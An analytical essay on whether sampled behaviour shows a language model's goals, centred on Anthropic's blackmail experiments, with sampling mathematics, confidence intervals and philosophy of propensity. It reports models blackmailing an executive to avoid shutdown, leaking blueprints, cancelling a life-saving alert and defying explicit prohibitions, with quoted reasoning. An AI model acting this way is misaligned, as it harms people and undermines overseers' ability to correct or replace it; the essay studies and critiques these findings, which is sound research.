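# Ascribing goals to language models from behaviour that appears in only some samples

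## How one model behaves differently on the same prompt

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and it can produce different texts from the same input. Often the texts differ only in wording, but many models now also send emails, run code and change files, so two runs can end in opposite actions. In one run, the model may accept that its operators are about to shut it down, while in another it may threaten the person in charge of the shutdown. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published experiments of this kind in 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*, in which a model with access to a fictional firm's email could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced.

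Researchers report the outcome of such a test as a rate, the share of runs on one scenario in which a specified behaviour occurs. A run (or sample, or rollout) is one complete output of the model on a given prompt, including its reasoning and any actions it takes. The scenario is all the instructions, fictional documents and tools the model receives in the test. A rate is fairly limited information, but readers tend to want to infer from it whether the model has a goal such as self-preservation. To judge whether they can, they need to know what produces the rate.

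### Where the variation comes from

Training leaves a model with a fixed set of numbers, its weights. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The weights and the text so far determine a score for every token that could come next.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with a vocabulary of four. A customer-support system has a refund complaint in front of it, and the possible next tokens are four actions: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, deny the request. The scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

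$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting outside the weights. A low temperature widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens, and a high one narrows them. The same four scores give these probabilities at three temperatures:

| Next action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
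| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A separate piece of software, the decoder, then picks a token. A greedy decoder always picks the most likely one. A sampling decoder draws a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random number generator and picks the token whose interval contains it. At temperature 1, the model looks up the order if the number is below 0.637 and escalates the case if it is between 0.637 and 0.839. A draw of 0.70 therefore leads the model to escalate at temperature 1, but to look up the order at temperature 0.5, although its scores are the same. The generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed with exactly the same computation produces the same text.

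Many decoders also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Under top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95, the decoder keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95. In the temperature-1 column, that set holds the first three actions. The chance of denial drops from 1.9% to zero, so a decoder setting alone can make a rare behaviour disappear from a test.

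The decoder appends the chosen token to the text, the model scores the vocabulary again, and this repeats until the output is complete. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ continuations of twenty tokens. Nobody can list the probabilities of them all, so testers run the model many times and count how often a behaviour appears.

The model's policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to outputs, given an input. It stays the same from one run to the next. *Heads or Tails* (2025), which treats language models as causal systems, separates this fixed part from the random part. It defines a language model as a probability distribution over the next token, paired with a function that takes this distribution and a random number and returns a token.

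Setting the temperature to zero, which software usually treats as greedy decoding, removes the random draw. But Anthropic warned in its 2025 API documentation that this does not guarantee identical runs. Companies that serve models process many customers' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can change the tokens' scores very slightly. Hydari and Iqbal explain that this can swap two nearly tied tokens, and that everything after that point may then differ.

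Testers cannot set the temperature for some recent models. According to the 2026 documentation of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and top-p settings. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users quote an error message they received when the temperature setting was rejected. Testers of such models have to use the company's sampling settings and cannot check how much the rate of a behaviour depends on them.

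### How one word can separate two runs

In an invented case, a model manages stock orders for a warehouse. Its inbox holds a notice that staff will switch it off at six and start a newer system, and the model can access the scheduler that holds the switch-off job. Its reasoning opens with "The shutdown is", and the next word is either "scheduled", with probability 0.7, or "premature", with probability 0.3.

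Whichever word the decoder draws, the model has to carry on from it. "The shutdown is scheduled for six" leads naturally to a list of things to finish before six, and in 95% of continuations the model writes handover notes. In the other 5% it deletes the switch-off job. "The shutdown is premature" calls for a reason (three orders are still open, say), and the reason calls for a remedy. Suppose that 60% of these continuations end with the model deleting the job. The overall rate of deletion is then

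$$0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.60 = 0.215.$$

In 100 runs, a tester would see about 21 or 22 deletions, give or take four. The weights and the prompt are the same in every run, so the difference between a run with handover notes and a run with a deletion comes from the output of a random number generator that has no connection with shutdowns.

Chance determines which runs end in deletion, but the 21.5% rate depends on the model's weights, the prompt and the decoder's settings. Any such rate therefore describes a model with particular settings on a particular scenario. A model with different weights might never delete the job. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds between the two words, from 7:3 to 49:9, and the probability of "premature" drops to about 0.155. If the later percentages stayed the same (in practice they would also change), the deletion rate would fall to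 about 13.5%. Under strictly repeatable greedy decoding, every run would be identical, so the rate would be either 0 or 100%.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, call a token a "forking token" if replacing it with another likely one leads to a very different outcome. In one example, a model asked who the British head of state is first writes "The current year is", then answers Elizabeth if the next token is 2021 and Charles if it is 2024. To look for such tokens, they generate one text, substitute each likely alternative at each position, and have the model complete the text many times from there. They tested only GPT-3.5, now an old model, but they say the procedure works with any language model.

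They also tentatively infer that if trivial tokens turn out to fork, such as "a" against "the", the model may not have planned its final response and may instead be settling the outcome as it goes. This matters for ascribing goals because people naturally picture a goal as being in place before the first word. But a fork shows only where in the text the outcome became likely. In the warehouse example, the fork was at "premature", which doesn't explain why that word had a probability of 0.3 to begin with.

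### Agents, reasoning text and judges

The tests at issue usually open with a system prompt, which is text that the developer or tester places before the user's message. Anthropic describes it as a way to give the model context and instructions, including a goal or a role. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the blackmail scenario in which the system prompt gives the model the role of "Alex", an AI system at a consulting firm, and instructions for writing an email so that the surrounding software will send it.

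That software makes the model into an agent. It reads the model's output, carries out any action it finds there, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Hydari and Iqbal point out that small differences become large ones at this step. A few different tokens in a chat may change only the wording, but in a tool call they can make the agent escalate a case instead of looking up an order, and the next call then starts from a different situation. Live tools add further variation, because a database or a web page may have changed since the last run. A tester who supplies the whole inbox as fixed text avoids that, and most of the remaining variation comes from sampling.

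Before it answers or acts, a model often writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, either because it was trained to or because the prompt asks for it. The decoder samples this text token by token, like any other output, though it can look like a record of deliberation that took place somewhere else. Macar and colleagues conclude that a single chain of thought is not enough to interpret a reasoning model, because the model defines a distribution over many possible chains. If one sample contains a chilling passage, another from the same prompt may contain nothing like it. Testers also cannot always read the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model always has its reasoning switched on, but by default the service returns the reasoning text empty.

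Researchers then have to classify the runs, often hundreds of long transcripts, and they mostly use a second language model, called the judge, to do it. The judge receives each transcript with written definitions and returns a label. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7 along with some fixed text-matching rules. Macar and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini and gave it six categories, in descending order of severity: explicit blackmail, veiled threats, whistleblowing, deception or social engineering, professional appeal, and acceptance.

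The measured rate of a behaviour also depends on how researchers define it. If a judge finds explicit threats in ten of 100 runs and veiled threats in eight others, the blackmail rate is 18% if veiled threats count and 10% if they don't. Classifying an email as blackmail also means reading it as a threat made to get something, so researchers have ascribed some purpose to the model before they ask about its goals.

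### Three things called a goal

Much of the confusion about models' goals comes from using the word "goal" for three different things. One of these is an assigned goal, which is an objective set by the prompt. In some versions of the blackmail scenario, for example, the system prompt contains the line "Your primary goal is to serve American interests." Nobody has to infer this goal from behaviour, because it is written in the prompt, and a tester can delete it.

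An apparent goal is an aim that makes sense of what the model does within a single run. Suppose the model's reasoning in one run contains the sentence "Self-preservation is critical" (Anthropic quotes this wording from its transcripts), and the model then emails the executive a threat that he can avert by cancelling the shutdown. The aim of staying in operation explains both the sentence and the email. The evidence for that aim comes from one transcript, and the next transcript may suggest a different aim or a cooperative one. An apparent goal can also be a means to the assigned goal. A model instructed to serve American interests can hardly do so after it is wiped, and it may resist the wipe only for that reason.

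A standing goal belongs to the model across runs and scenarios and explains its behaviour in them. A standing goal of self-preservation, if some model had one, ought to show itself outside the email scenario. The same model might, for example, alter a script that would delete its weights when it came across one during a routine coding job, with nothing in the prompt about its own survival. (Whether such a goal would belong to the model or to the character that its text portrays, such as Alex, is a further question.)

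In ordinary English, it is easy to slip from a claim about one run to a claim about every run. "The model blackmailed him to save itself" can be a fair description of one run. "The model wants to save itself" sounds like a shorter version of the same remark, but it also covers the runs in which the model wrote its handover notes and stopped.

### From a fraction to a goal

The problem can now be put in two sentences. The first is an observation:

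> In scenario S, model M does B in a fraction p of runs.

The second is an explanation:

> M has goal G.

Anyone with access to the model can check the observed frequency by rerunning the scenario with the same settings and the same definition of B. The explanation adds a cause for that frequency and has implications for scenarios that nobody has run.

The difference between the two sentences is easy to overlook when p is close to 1. It is clearer at p = 0.2, because a goal that is supposed to explain the behaviour in twenty runs out of a hundred must also be compatible with its absence in the other eighty. The goal may be present in every run but usually outweighed by other considerations. Or it may appear only in the text of those twenty runs, in which case it is an apparent goal and the model has no standing one. We cannot tell from the fraction alone which is true. Nor can we simply read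 p as the strength of the goal, since in the warehouse example a change of temperature lowered the rate from 21.5% to about 13.5% without changing the weights.

For the version of its scenario without an assigned goal, Anthropic said it was unclear how much of the behaviour came from an inherent desire for self-preservation, how much from faulty reasoning about the company's interests, and how much from suspicion of the set-up. The fraction of samples that show the behaviour would not distinguish these causes, so ascribing a goal to the model requires further evidence.

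## The blackmail experiments and the three claims drawn from them

Anthropic's blackmail experiments are probably the best-known case in which readers have inferred what a model wants from its behaviour in a fraction of runs. The first result appeared in the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model family. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the passage on his blog. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in 84% of runs, even though emails in the test described its replacement as more capable and as sharing its values.

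The full study followed in June 2025 and covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Its figures describe models of that time. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. The 2025 figures still matter for the question of goals because Anthropic tested the threat of replacement both with and without an assigned goal, and most of the dispute is about those figures.

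### What the model reads

The model plays Alex, an AI that oversees a fictional company's email and can send messages without human approval. Its assigned goal is to serve American interests. The emails it reads show that the company is moving towards a "global perspective" and that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, will shut Alex down that afternoon. Alex's replacement, NALA, will follow the company's new agenda. Other messages show that Kyle is having an affair.

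Anthropic first tried this with Claude Sonnet 3.6 operating a simulated desktop, where it read the screen and clicked through an email program. In the run that Anthropic published, the model inferred the affair from a short exchange about a tie left under a bed. It then listed five options: accept the shutdown, threaten Kyle, tell his wife, tell all the staff, or ask him to talk. It chose the threat and sent it with seven minutes left. The researchers supplied the emails as text in the main experiments because the desktop method was too slow for hundreds of runs on many models.

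The prompt in the blackmail experiments asked every model to deliberate about its next steps before acting. It also told the model to analyse its situation and what this implied "for your ability to continue pursuing your goals". *AIs will be used in unhinged configurations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes this line, which critics later singled out.

The researchers varied the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's direction. They removed the threat by adding emails stating clearly that the company would not replace the model. They removed the conflict by deleting the assigned goal and describing NALA as a better-performing system with the same priorities. In the control condition, they removed both. They ran each model 100 times per condition.

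### How the researchers raised the rate

The scenario did not produce high rates at first. Anthropic says its researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely in two models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, mentioned "iterating hundreds of prompts" in a post that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*.

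Much of the revision removed alternatives to blackmail. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, so an honest appeal looked useless. The chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach for the next few hours and could not overrule him. The people next in line for Kyle's job shared his views, so getting him dismissed would not help much. Anthropic says it designed the scenario this way to push misbehaviour into a single category that was easy to count, and to compare many models on the same act.

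The design also affects what the rate means. Suppose a team writes 200 drafts of a scenario, and the model blackmails in anywhere from none to nearly all of the runs, depending on the draft. If the team keeps the draft with the highest rate, that rate says little about the other 199, and less about situations that nobody designed. (Neuroscientists and statisticians have a name for the related mistake of explaining an effect from data selected for showing it, circular analysis.)

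Tuning cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the researchers tuned the prompts only on Claude models. Eleven of the 16 models, including some from Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, blackmailed in at least 65% of runs when they faced both a threat and a goal conflict. Anthropic had not expected the prompts to work so well on other companies' models, and thezvi thinks the result makes it much less likely that the blackmail is a weird edge case. The result is strong evidence against a quirk of Claude's training. It is weaker evidence that all these models would show the same tendency in other situations, because they all read the same emails, had the same alternatives ruled out, and may have responded to the same cues.

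### What the models did

Three of the models show how much the results depended on the condition:

| Condition | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conflict and threat of replacement | 96% | 80% | 65% |
| Threat of replacement alone | 86% | 0% | 1% |
| Neither (control) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the top row, the three models differ in degree. With the threat alone and no conflict over the assigned goal, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in most runs, while the other two almost never did. Across all 16 models, nine had rates between 25% and 86% in this condition and the other seven had rates of 6% or less. The combined condition hides this difference between GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, so a reader who saw only that condition might suppose that they were doing much the same thing for the same reason.

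A separate experiment removed the threat and kept the goal conflict. The model worked for a military contractor, and a supposed rival firm that claimed to share the model's goal asked for confidential blueprints. The emails included a guarantee that the company would not shut down or restrict the model, and made clear that a leak would not increase the model's influence there. All 16 models leaked the blueprints in at least some runs, with rates from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for three others. Claude Opus 4 leaked in 57% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 99%. In the control version without a goal conflict, the only leak occurred in one run of Llama 4 Maverick.

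Anthropic concludes that agentic misalignment does not require self-preservation as a motive, which seems right. The assigned goal explains GPT-4.1's behaviour much better than survival does, because the model leaked a file almost every time when only the goal was at stake and never blackmailed when only its continued operation was at stake. The comparison is imperfect because leaking a file to someone who asks for it is easier than composing a threat.

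The content of the assigned goal also mattered. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in the espionage scenario, arranged in four opposing pairs, and reversed the company's position to match. The model leaked in some runs under every goal, but the rate was 84% when the goal concerned individual autonomy and 2% when it was to put ethical principles first. A fixed aim across all scenarios would not by itself predict such a spread. The behaviour depends heavily on the prompt, although something in the model must still determine how far it will go for a goal that someone else wrote.

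In the most extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room with falling oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. The researchers instructed it in the prompt to cancel only alerts it was certain were false. They first ran a control that gave the model no motive to let Kyle die. They excluded any model that cancelled the alert in more than 1% of those runs, since it had presumably misunderstood the task. Of the ten models left, Claude Opus 4 cancelled the alert in 65% of runs, DeepSeek-R1 in 94% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. Anthropic calls this set-up extremely contrived and doesn't expect anyone to build such a system.

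The researchers also tested whether prohibitions would stop the behaviour by adding three to the system prompt, including one against using personal affairs as leverage. With both the threat and the goal conflict in place, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, and its espionage rate from 96% to 75%. (The espionage figures are higher than the 57% above because this version included the threat.) The fall shows that the model responds to being told not to blackmail. But in 37 runs it did what the prompt expressly forbade, which is hard to describe as simple obedience. It might still have been obeying in a more complicated way, because the prompt also said that serving American interests was its primary goal, so it had to settle a conflict between two instructions. Adding the same prohibition to the version with no assigned goal would be a cleaner test.

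In some runs without blackmail, the model still disclosed the affair. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote to Kyle's wife about it and disguised the message as an automated alert required by company policy. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told the whole staff. So we can't treat the blackmail rate as the share of runs in which the model resisted shutdown, or assume that it accepted replacement in the rest.

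### How precise 96 out of 100 is

If Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4 another 100 times in the same condition, it might well count 93 or 98 cases of blackmail instead of 96. The measured rate is an estimate of the true rate, which is the probability that the model, in this scenario and with these settings, produces a run that the judge counts as blackmail. A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty in this estimate as a range around the measured rate. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

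One common procedure is the Wilson interval, which works well even when a rate is close to 0 or 100%. For a measured rate $\hat p$ in $n$ runs, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.96$ and $n = 100$, this gives

$$\frac{0.9792 \pm 0.0429}{1.0384},$$

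or about 90% to 98%. For the 37% under the prohibition, the same formula gives about 28% to 47%. The two ranges are far apart, so luck in the draw of runs cannot plausibly explain the fall.

Fewer runs make the interval wider. Lynch and colleagues ran each model only 20 times in their 2026 scenarios. In one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in an AI training job in 19 of 20 runs. That rate of 95% is nearly the same as Claude Opus 4's, but the interval extends from about 76% to 99%. Lynch and colleagues point out that these intervals account for chance variation between sets of 20 runs but not for mistakes by the judge.

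The intervals also don't account for the choice of scenario, which matters more for the question of goals. If Anthropic had run the same prompt 10,000 times and found blackmail in 96% of runs, the interval would shrink to between 95.6% and 96.4%. But that figure would apply to only one set of emails, and we would know no more about how the model behaves in a different scenario, such as one where the chief executive answers the phone. For a claim about replacement scenarios in general, the relevant sample size is the number of different scenarios. The study had only a handful, and the researchers picked them because they produced harm.

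### Existence, propensity and goal

People have drawn at least three claims from these results, often in the same breath, and the claims need quite different evidence.

The existence claim is that a model can blackmail someone unprompted, meaning that it does so in at least one scenario where nobody tells it to. A single run establishes this if the judge has classified it correctly. The other 95 cases guard against a misread transcript or a freak event, but they don't make the claim any stronger. "Unprompted" here means only that the prompt contained no instruction to blackmail; it did contain a goal, a deadline and a compromising secret.

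The propensity claim is that a model tends to blackmail, for example when someone is about to replace it. The blackmail rate is relevant, but the claim covers more than one set of emails. It therefore has to specify the conditions under which the model is supposed to have this tendency, and it needs evidence from more than one scenario that meets them. The propensity claim could be false of a model even if the existence claim is true. For example, a model that blackmails in 96% of runs on one carefully built scenario and in none on a thousand ordinary scenarios has no general tendency to blackmail.

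The goal claim is that the model blackmails because it wants to survive. Even a well-established tendency to resist replacement would not show that this is the cause. A model might reliably resist replacement because it treats its assigned task as unfinished, or because emails about a secret shutdown resemble the beginning of a certain kind of story.

Anthropic's own text moves between the three claims, and a reader could find a sentence in it to support any of them. Anthropic writes that most models showed "at least some propensity to blackmail", which is a claim about tendency, though perhaps only for this scenario. It also writes that the research "in no way suggested" that models have a penchant for blackmailing people spontaneously. Yet it defines agentic misalignment as behaviour in which models "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions", so anyone who applies the term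 is also making a claim about intention.

### The contrivance objection

The most detailed criticism of the propensity claim comes from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI "scheming" (the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Their objection to the blackmail study can be laid out as follows:

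1. Current models do nothing until someone gives them an input, so researchers can only study a model's tendencies through scenarios that they write themselves.
2. In the blackmail scenario, the researchers gave the model an objective, placed an unethical route to it in plain view, blocked the other routes and applied strong pressure.
3. A model may take the unethical route because the scenario steers it there.
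4. The experiment does not establish whether the model would do the same in a less contrived scenario.
5. The results therefore show that models can generate such behaviour, but reveal fairly little about their propensity for it or about how common it would be in real use.

The ape research offers a precedent for the worry about steering. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who tried to teach a chimpanzee named Nim to sign, reviewed his recordings and found that the trainers had been unconsciously cueing the signs they hoped to see. Anthropic's researchers shaped their scenario deliberately and said so, but a propensity claim faces the same problem, because some of the behaviour may come from the cueing.

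The two sides agree on the facts of the design. Summerfield and colleagues write that the researchers "admit" in supplementary material to having blocked the alternatives. That is a little unfair, since the main text has a passage on making the harmful behaviour necessary. It also warns that placing so much relevant information together may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the model uses the details it is given because the story seems to require it.

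The idea that the scenario steers the model is more disputable. Summerfield and colleagues argue that telling scheming from ordinary instruction-following requires a theory of how models choose between competing goals, which nobody has set out. They suggest checking whether the effect depends on a menacing cover story. For example, a model told to recommend one dessert may waver if it learns that another is better, without anyone considering this an existential risk.

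Instruction-following in the ordinary sense explains the combined condition well, since the prompt assigns a goal and the model may simply be pursuing it too hard. It cannot explain the result with the threat alone, where Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% of runs even though NALA had the same priorities and the prompt gave no goal or instruction for blackmail to serve. One could reply that the line about "your ability to continue pursuing your goals" was a strong hint. In an exchange reproduced by thezvi, Wyatt Walls pointed to a test suggesting that the self-preservation was tied to that one line, and Lynch answered that the behaviour persisted without it. These two brief posts don't settle how much the line contributes, but they show that its effect can be tested.

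The blogger nostalgebraist, a harsh critic of the study, informally tested less contrived versions of the scenario, rewritten to look more like real use and to give the model fewer legitimate grounds for concern. According to thezvi, nostalgebraist was surprised to find that Claude Opus 4 still very often acted strategically to preserve itself, though the line about goals seemed to affect the result. This is some evidence that the behaviour doesn't depend on the strangest details, but it comes from a quick exercise on a few variants of one story, and a general propensity claim would need a wider range of scenarios.

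*AIs will be used in unhinged configurations* responds to the objection by arguing that real deployments also contain bizarre set-ups, which result from common prompting tricks and from bugs and odd choices in the software around the model. If so, a contrived scenario can still be relevant to safety. How relevant depends on how often such set-ups occur and how closely they resemble the test, and the blackmail rate measures neither.

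### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic and posts in a personal capacity, welcomed the criticism and accepted much of it. His main reply is that researchers run such experiments for different purposes, and that the kind of controls an experiment needs depends on its purpose.

He agrees that measuring a propensity requires control conditions. A researcher can get a model to display almost any tendency by instructing it to, so a display without a comparison is almost no evidence of a propensity. A single demonstration may be enough to show that a model is capable of something sophisticated, as long as the behaviour is too complex to occur by chance. But he classes the blackmail study as red-teaming, which means searching for cases in which a model's safety training fails. A red team tries to refute a universal statement, such as "this model always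 acts as its developer intends", and one counterexample refutes it, however odd the circumstances.

If a developer claims that its model will never threaten a person, one transcript containing a threat disproves the claim. This holds even if the scenario was unlikely, because "never" covers unlikely scenarios too. It is also reasonable to search hundreds of prompts for such a transcript. The search only becomes a problem when someone treats the rate of threats on the selected prompt as a measure of how the model usually behaves.

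So Hubinger's reply defends the existence claim, which Summerfield and colleagues had already granted. They contest the propensity claim, and he largely accepts their standard for it. The two sides disagree about whether it is appropriate to describe models in terms of beliefs and intentions at all, and on this point the critics compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster. But the two sides are closer than the tone of the debate suggests on what the blackmail rate can establish.

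In the study's controls, no model blackmailed anyone when both the threat and the goal conflict were absent. Anthropic infers that these factors caused the blackmail, while allowing that there may be other causes. This is a reasonable inference about a scenario in which other options are closed off and the model has access to a compromising secret. But controls that keep the rest of the scenario fixed can't show whether the same factors would lead to blackmail if other options were open. A claim about general propensity needs a wider range of scenarios as well as controls.

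Lynch and colleagues apply much the same standard to their own later work. They describe their frequency figures as rough estimates, because they were searching for failures and the scenarios contain details tailored to the models they were iterating on. They add that a low rate for some other model may only mean that they did not find the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

The scenario may also have been meant to persuade. Willison (2026) quotes an unnamed member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", policymakers in particular. This is one person's account, reported second-hand, and the transcripts are real even if they were meant to persuade. But if the scenario became famous partly because it was vivid, that is one more reason not to treat it as typical.

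### Who says the model wanted to survive

Anthropic says that the models calculated that harm was the best route to their goals, rather than stumbling into it. The evidence for this is the models' written reasoning. GPT-4.5, for example, writes of an "imminent threat of termination to my existence" before it proposes to use Kyle's "sensitive personal situation". Such reasoning may not reveal what caused the act. Anthropic is more cautious about what the goal was. It lists self-preservation as only one of three possible causes of the behaviour in the threat-alone condition, and suspects a combination.

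Hubinger goes further in a comment on the versions without a goal conflict, writing that the model blackmails solely to avoid being taken offline, with no higher aim, "just for self-preservation". His point was partly ethical. A commenter had argued that many sane humans would do the same, and he answered that self-preservation is fine in humans but frightening in an AI. But the study's evidence does not support the claim that self-preservation was the only motive. Some transcripts from that condition include the argument that the shutdown would be bad for the company, and others include the argument that Kyle's affair made him untrustworthy or that nobody could verify his description of NALA. These are poor reasons for blackmail, but they differ from a bare wish to stay in operation. Hubinger's remark may accurately describe some runs, and so an apparent goal in them, but the published material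 does not show that it describes them all.

The legal scholar Peter Salib (2025) clearly states the self-preservation reading in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, writing that the models "reliably chose to harm humans and save themselves". He takes no position on whether they have "true" intentions, and he accepts that their written reasoning may not reflect what produced the behaviour. He argues that because misconduct was very common under threat and almost absent in the controls, it must have been purposeful, at least in the behaviourist sense.

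This argument has two problems. First, the control removed both the threat and the goal conflict, so comparing it with the combined condition cannot show that the models' purpose was to avoid shutdown. Comparing the threat-alone condition with the control isolates the effect of the threat. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% of runs with the threat alone and 0% in the control, which gives Salib's reading some support, but GPT-4.1's rate was 0% in both. Second, Salib says that the models misbehaved at high rates under all the conditions, including those with no explicit goal, although seven of the 16 blackmailed in 6% of runs or fewer when the threat stood alone. He also calls blackmail nearly ubiquitous based on five models with rates of 79% or more, but four of the full set of 16 had rates of 15% or less in the same condition.

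The other problem is that behaviour can be purposeful without survival being its ultimate purpose. To illustrate self-preservation as a motive, Salib quotes a run of Claude Opus 4 in which the replacement supposedly had identical values. In its reasoning, the model called self-preservation critical and explained why: "If the wipe proceeds, I lose all ability to advance my mandate." In that wording, survival matters because of the mandate, so the passage fits a model trying to keep doing its job at least as well as it fits one that wants to exist for its own sake.

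## From a rate to a propensity

If a model blackmails an executive in 20% of runs on one scenario, it seems natural to say that the model has a propensity to blackmail. People who test AI systems mostly use the word in its everyday sense. Summerfield and colleagues define a propensity as an agent's tendency to attempt an act, and contrast it with a capability, the ability to perform the act. A model might try to prevent its shutdown without knowing the right commands, or it might know the commands and use them only when told to.

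Philosophers use the word "propensity" in a debate about what probabilities are, and their standard examples are dice, coins and radium atoms. They had to decide whether the propensity belongs to the die alone or to the die together with the way someone throws it. Reports of blackmail rates usually ascribe the rate to the model without addressing this question.

### The die and the throw

An older view, frequentism, identifies the probability of an outcome with its share of a series of trials. Karl Popper held a version of it until the 1950s, but argued against it in *The Propensity Interpretation of Probability* (1959). In his example, a loaded die shows a six in a quarter of throws, and a very long series of throws with it includes two or three throws of a fair die. Sixes still make up about a quarter of the series, but the probability of a six on each of the fair die's throws is one in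 six, even though those throws belong to the same series. A log of 1,000 test runs would raise the same problem if three of them came from an older version of the model.

Popper concluded that a probability depends on the conditions that produce the outcome. In *Karl Popper’s Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, Rosenthal (2006) explains that, on this view, saying an outcome $A_i$ has probability $p_i$ means that the experimental set-up has a tendency of relative strength $p_i$ to produce it.

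Charles Sanders Peirce had proposed something similar in 1910, when he wrote that a die has a "would-be", a property much like a person's habit. But Peirce ascribed this property to the die itself, while Popper ascribed it to the whole arrangement for throwing the die, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out. Popper's version fits the physics better. A die with a lead weight under one face favours the opposite face when someone rolls it on a table, but has no such bias in orbit, where it never settles on any face.

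If a model blackmails in 20% of samples in a test, that rate is a property of the model, the prompt, the tools and the decoder's settings together. Calling it the model's propensity requires a further argument.

Philosophers also disagree about what the probability measures. On Ronald Giere's single-case view (1973), a die has a weak tendency to show a three on a particular throw, and 1/6 is the strength of that tendency. Donald Gillies, in *Varieties of propensity* (2000), defends a long-run version, in which repeatable conditions have a propensity to produce frequencies close to the probabilities over many repetitions. On a long-run theory such as Popper's early one, the set-up has an extremely strong tendency to show a three in about a sixth of throws, so 1/6 is not the strength of the tendency.

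A 20% blackmail rate could mean a weak tendency to blackmail on each run, or a strong tendency, over many runs, to blackmail in about a fifth of them. Anyone who interprets the rate as a faint wish to survive assumes the first, single-case reading, which the frequency gives no reason to prefer.

The long-run reading fits language models better. With a known seed, a particular run either contains blackmail or doesn't, and the 20% applies only if the seed is unspecified. *A Modest Proposal About Chance* separates general probabilities, which apply to a class of events and have the form "B given A", from single-case probabilities, which apply to one event at a particular time and place. A blackmail rate estimates the general probability of blackmail given this model, prompt and sampler.

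Rosenthal objects that Popper's approach is circular. Popper held that a propensity shows itself in long-run frequencies, but a fair die can land on six every time. The chance of this in $n$ throws is $(1/6)^n$, which is small when $n$ is large but never zero. The expected frequency is therefore only highly probable, so using it to explain probability already relies on the idea of probability. A language model's observed frequency can likewise differ from its propensity. A model with a true blackmail rate of 20% has about a 1.2% chance of producing no blackmail in 20 runs.

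The circularity is less of a problem here than in physics, because a language model's software computes its probabilities explicitly. *Philosophy of Probability & Statistical Modelling* advocates distinguishing propensities, probabilities and frequencies, which is fairly easy to do for language models. The weights and surrounding software together have propensities, the policy assigns probabilities to outputs, and the tester measures a frequency.

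Another complaint about propensities does apply to language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the charge that propensities are empty, like the "dormitive virtue" that a doctor in Molière uses to explain why opium puts people to sleep. "The model blackmailed someone because it has a propensity to blackmail" is the same kind of explanation. A propensity claim can predict the model's behaviour in further runs, but it doesn't identify the cause.

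### When the propensity is the model's own

In *Finkish Dispositions*, the philosopher David Lewis considers a case in which a certain disc would cause him to have a sensation of yellow if he and the disc came together. We can say that the disc is disposed to influence him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the pair is disposed to respond to the meeting. In simple cases, it doesn't matter which we say. We can describe a prompt and a model in the same way, saying either that the blackmail scenario tends to draw threats from models or that Claude Opus 4 tends to respond to it with threats.

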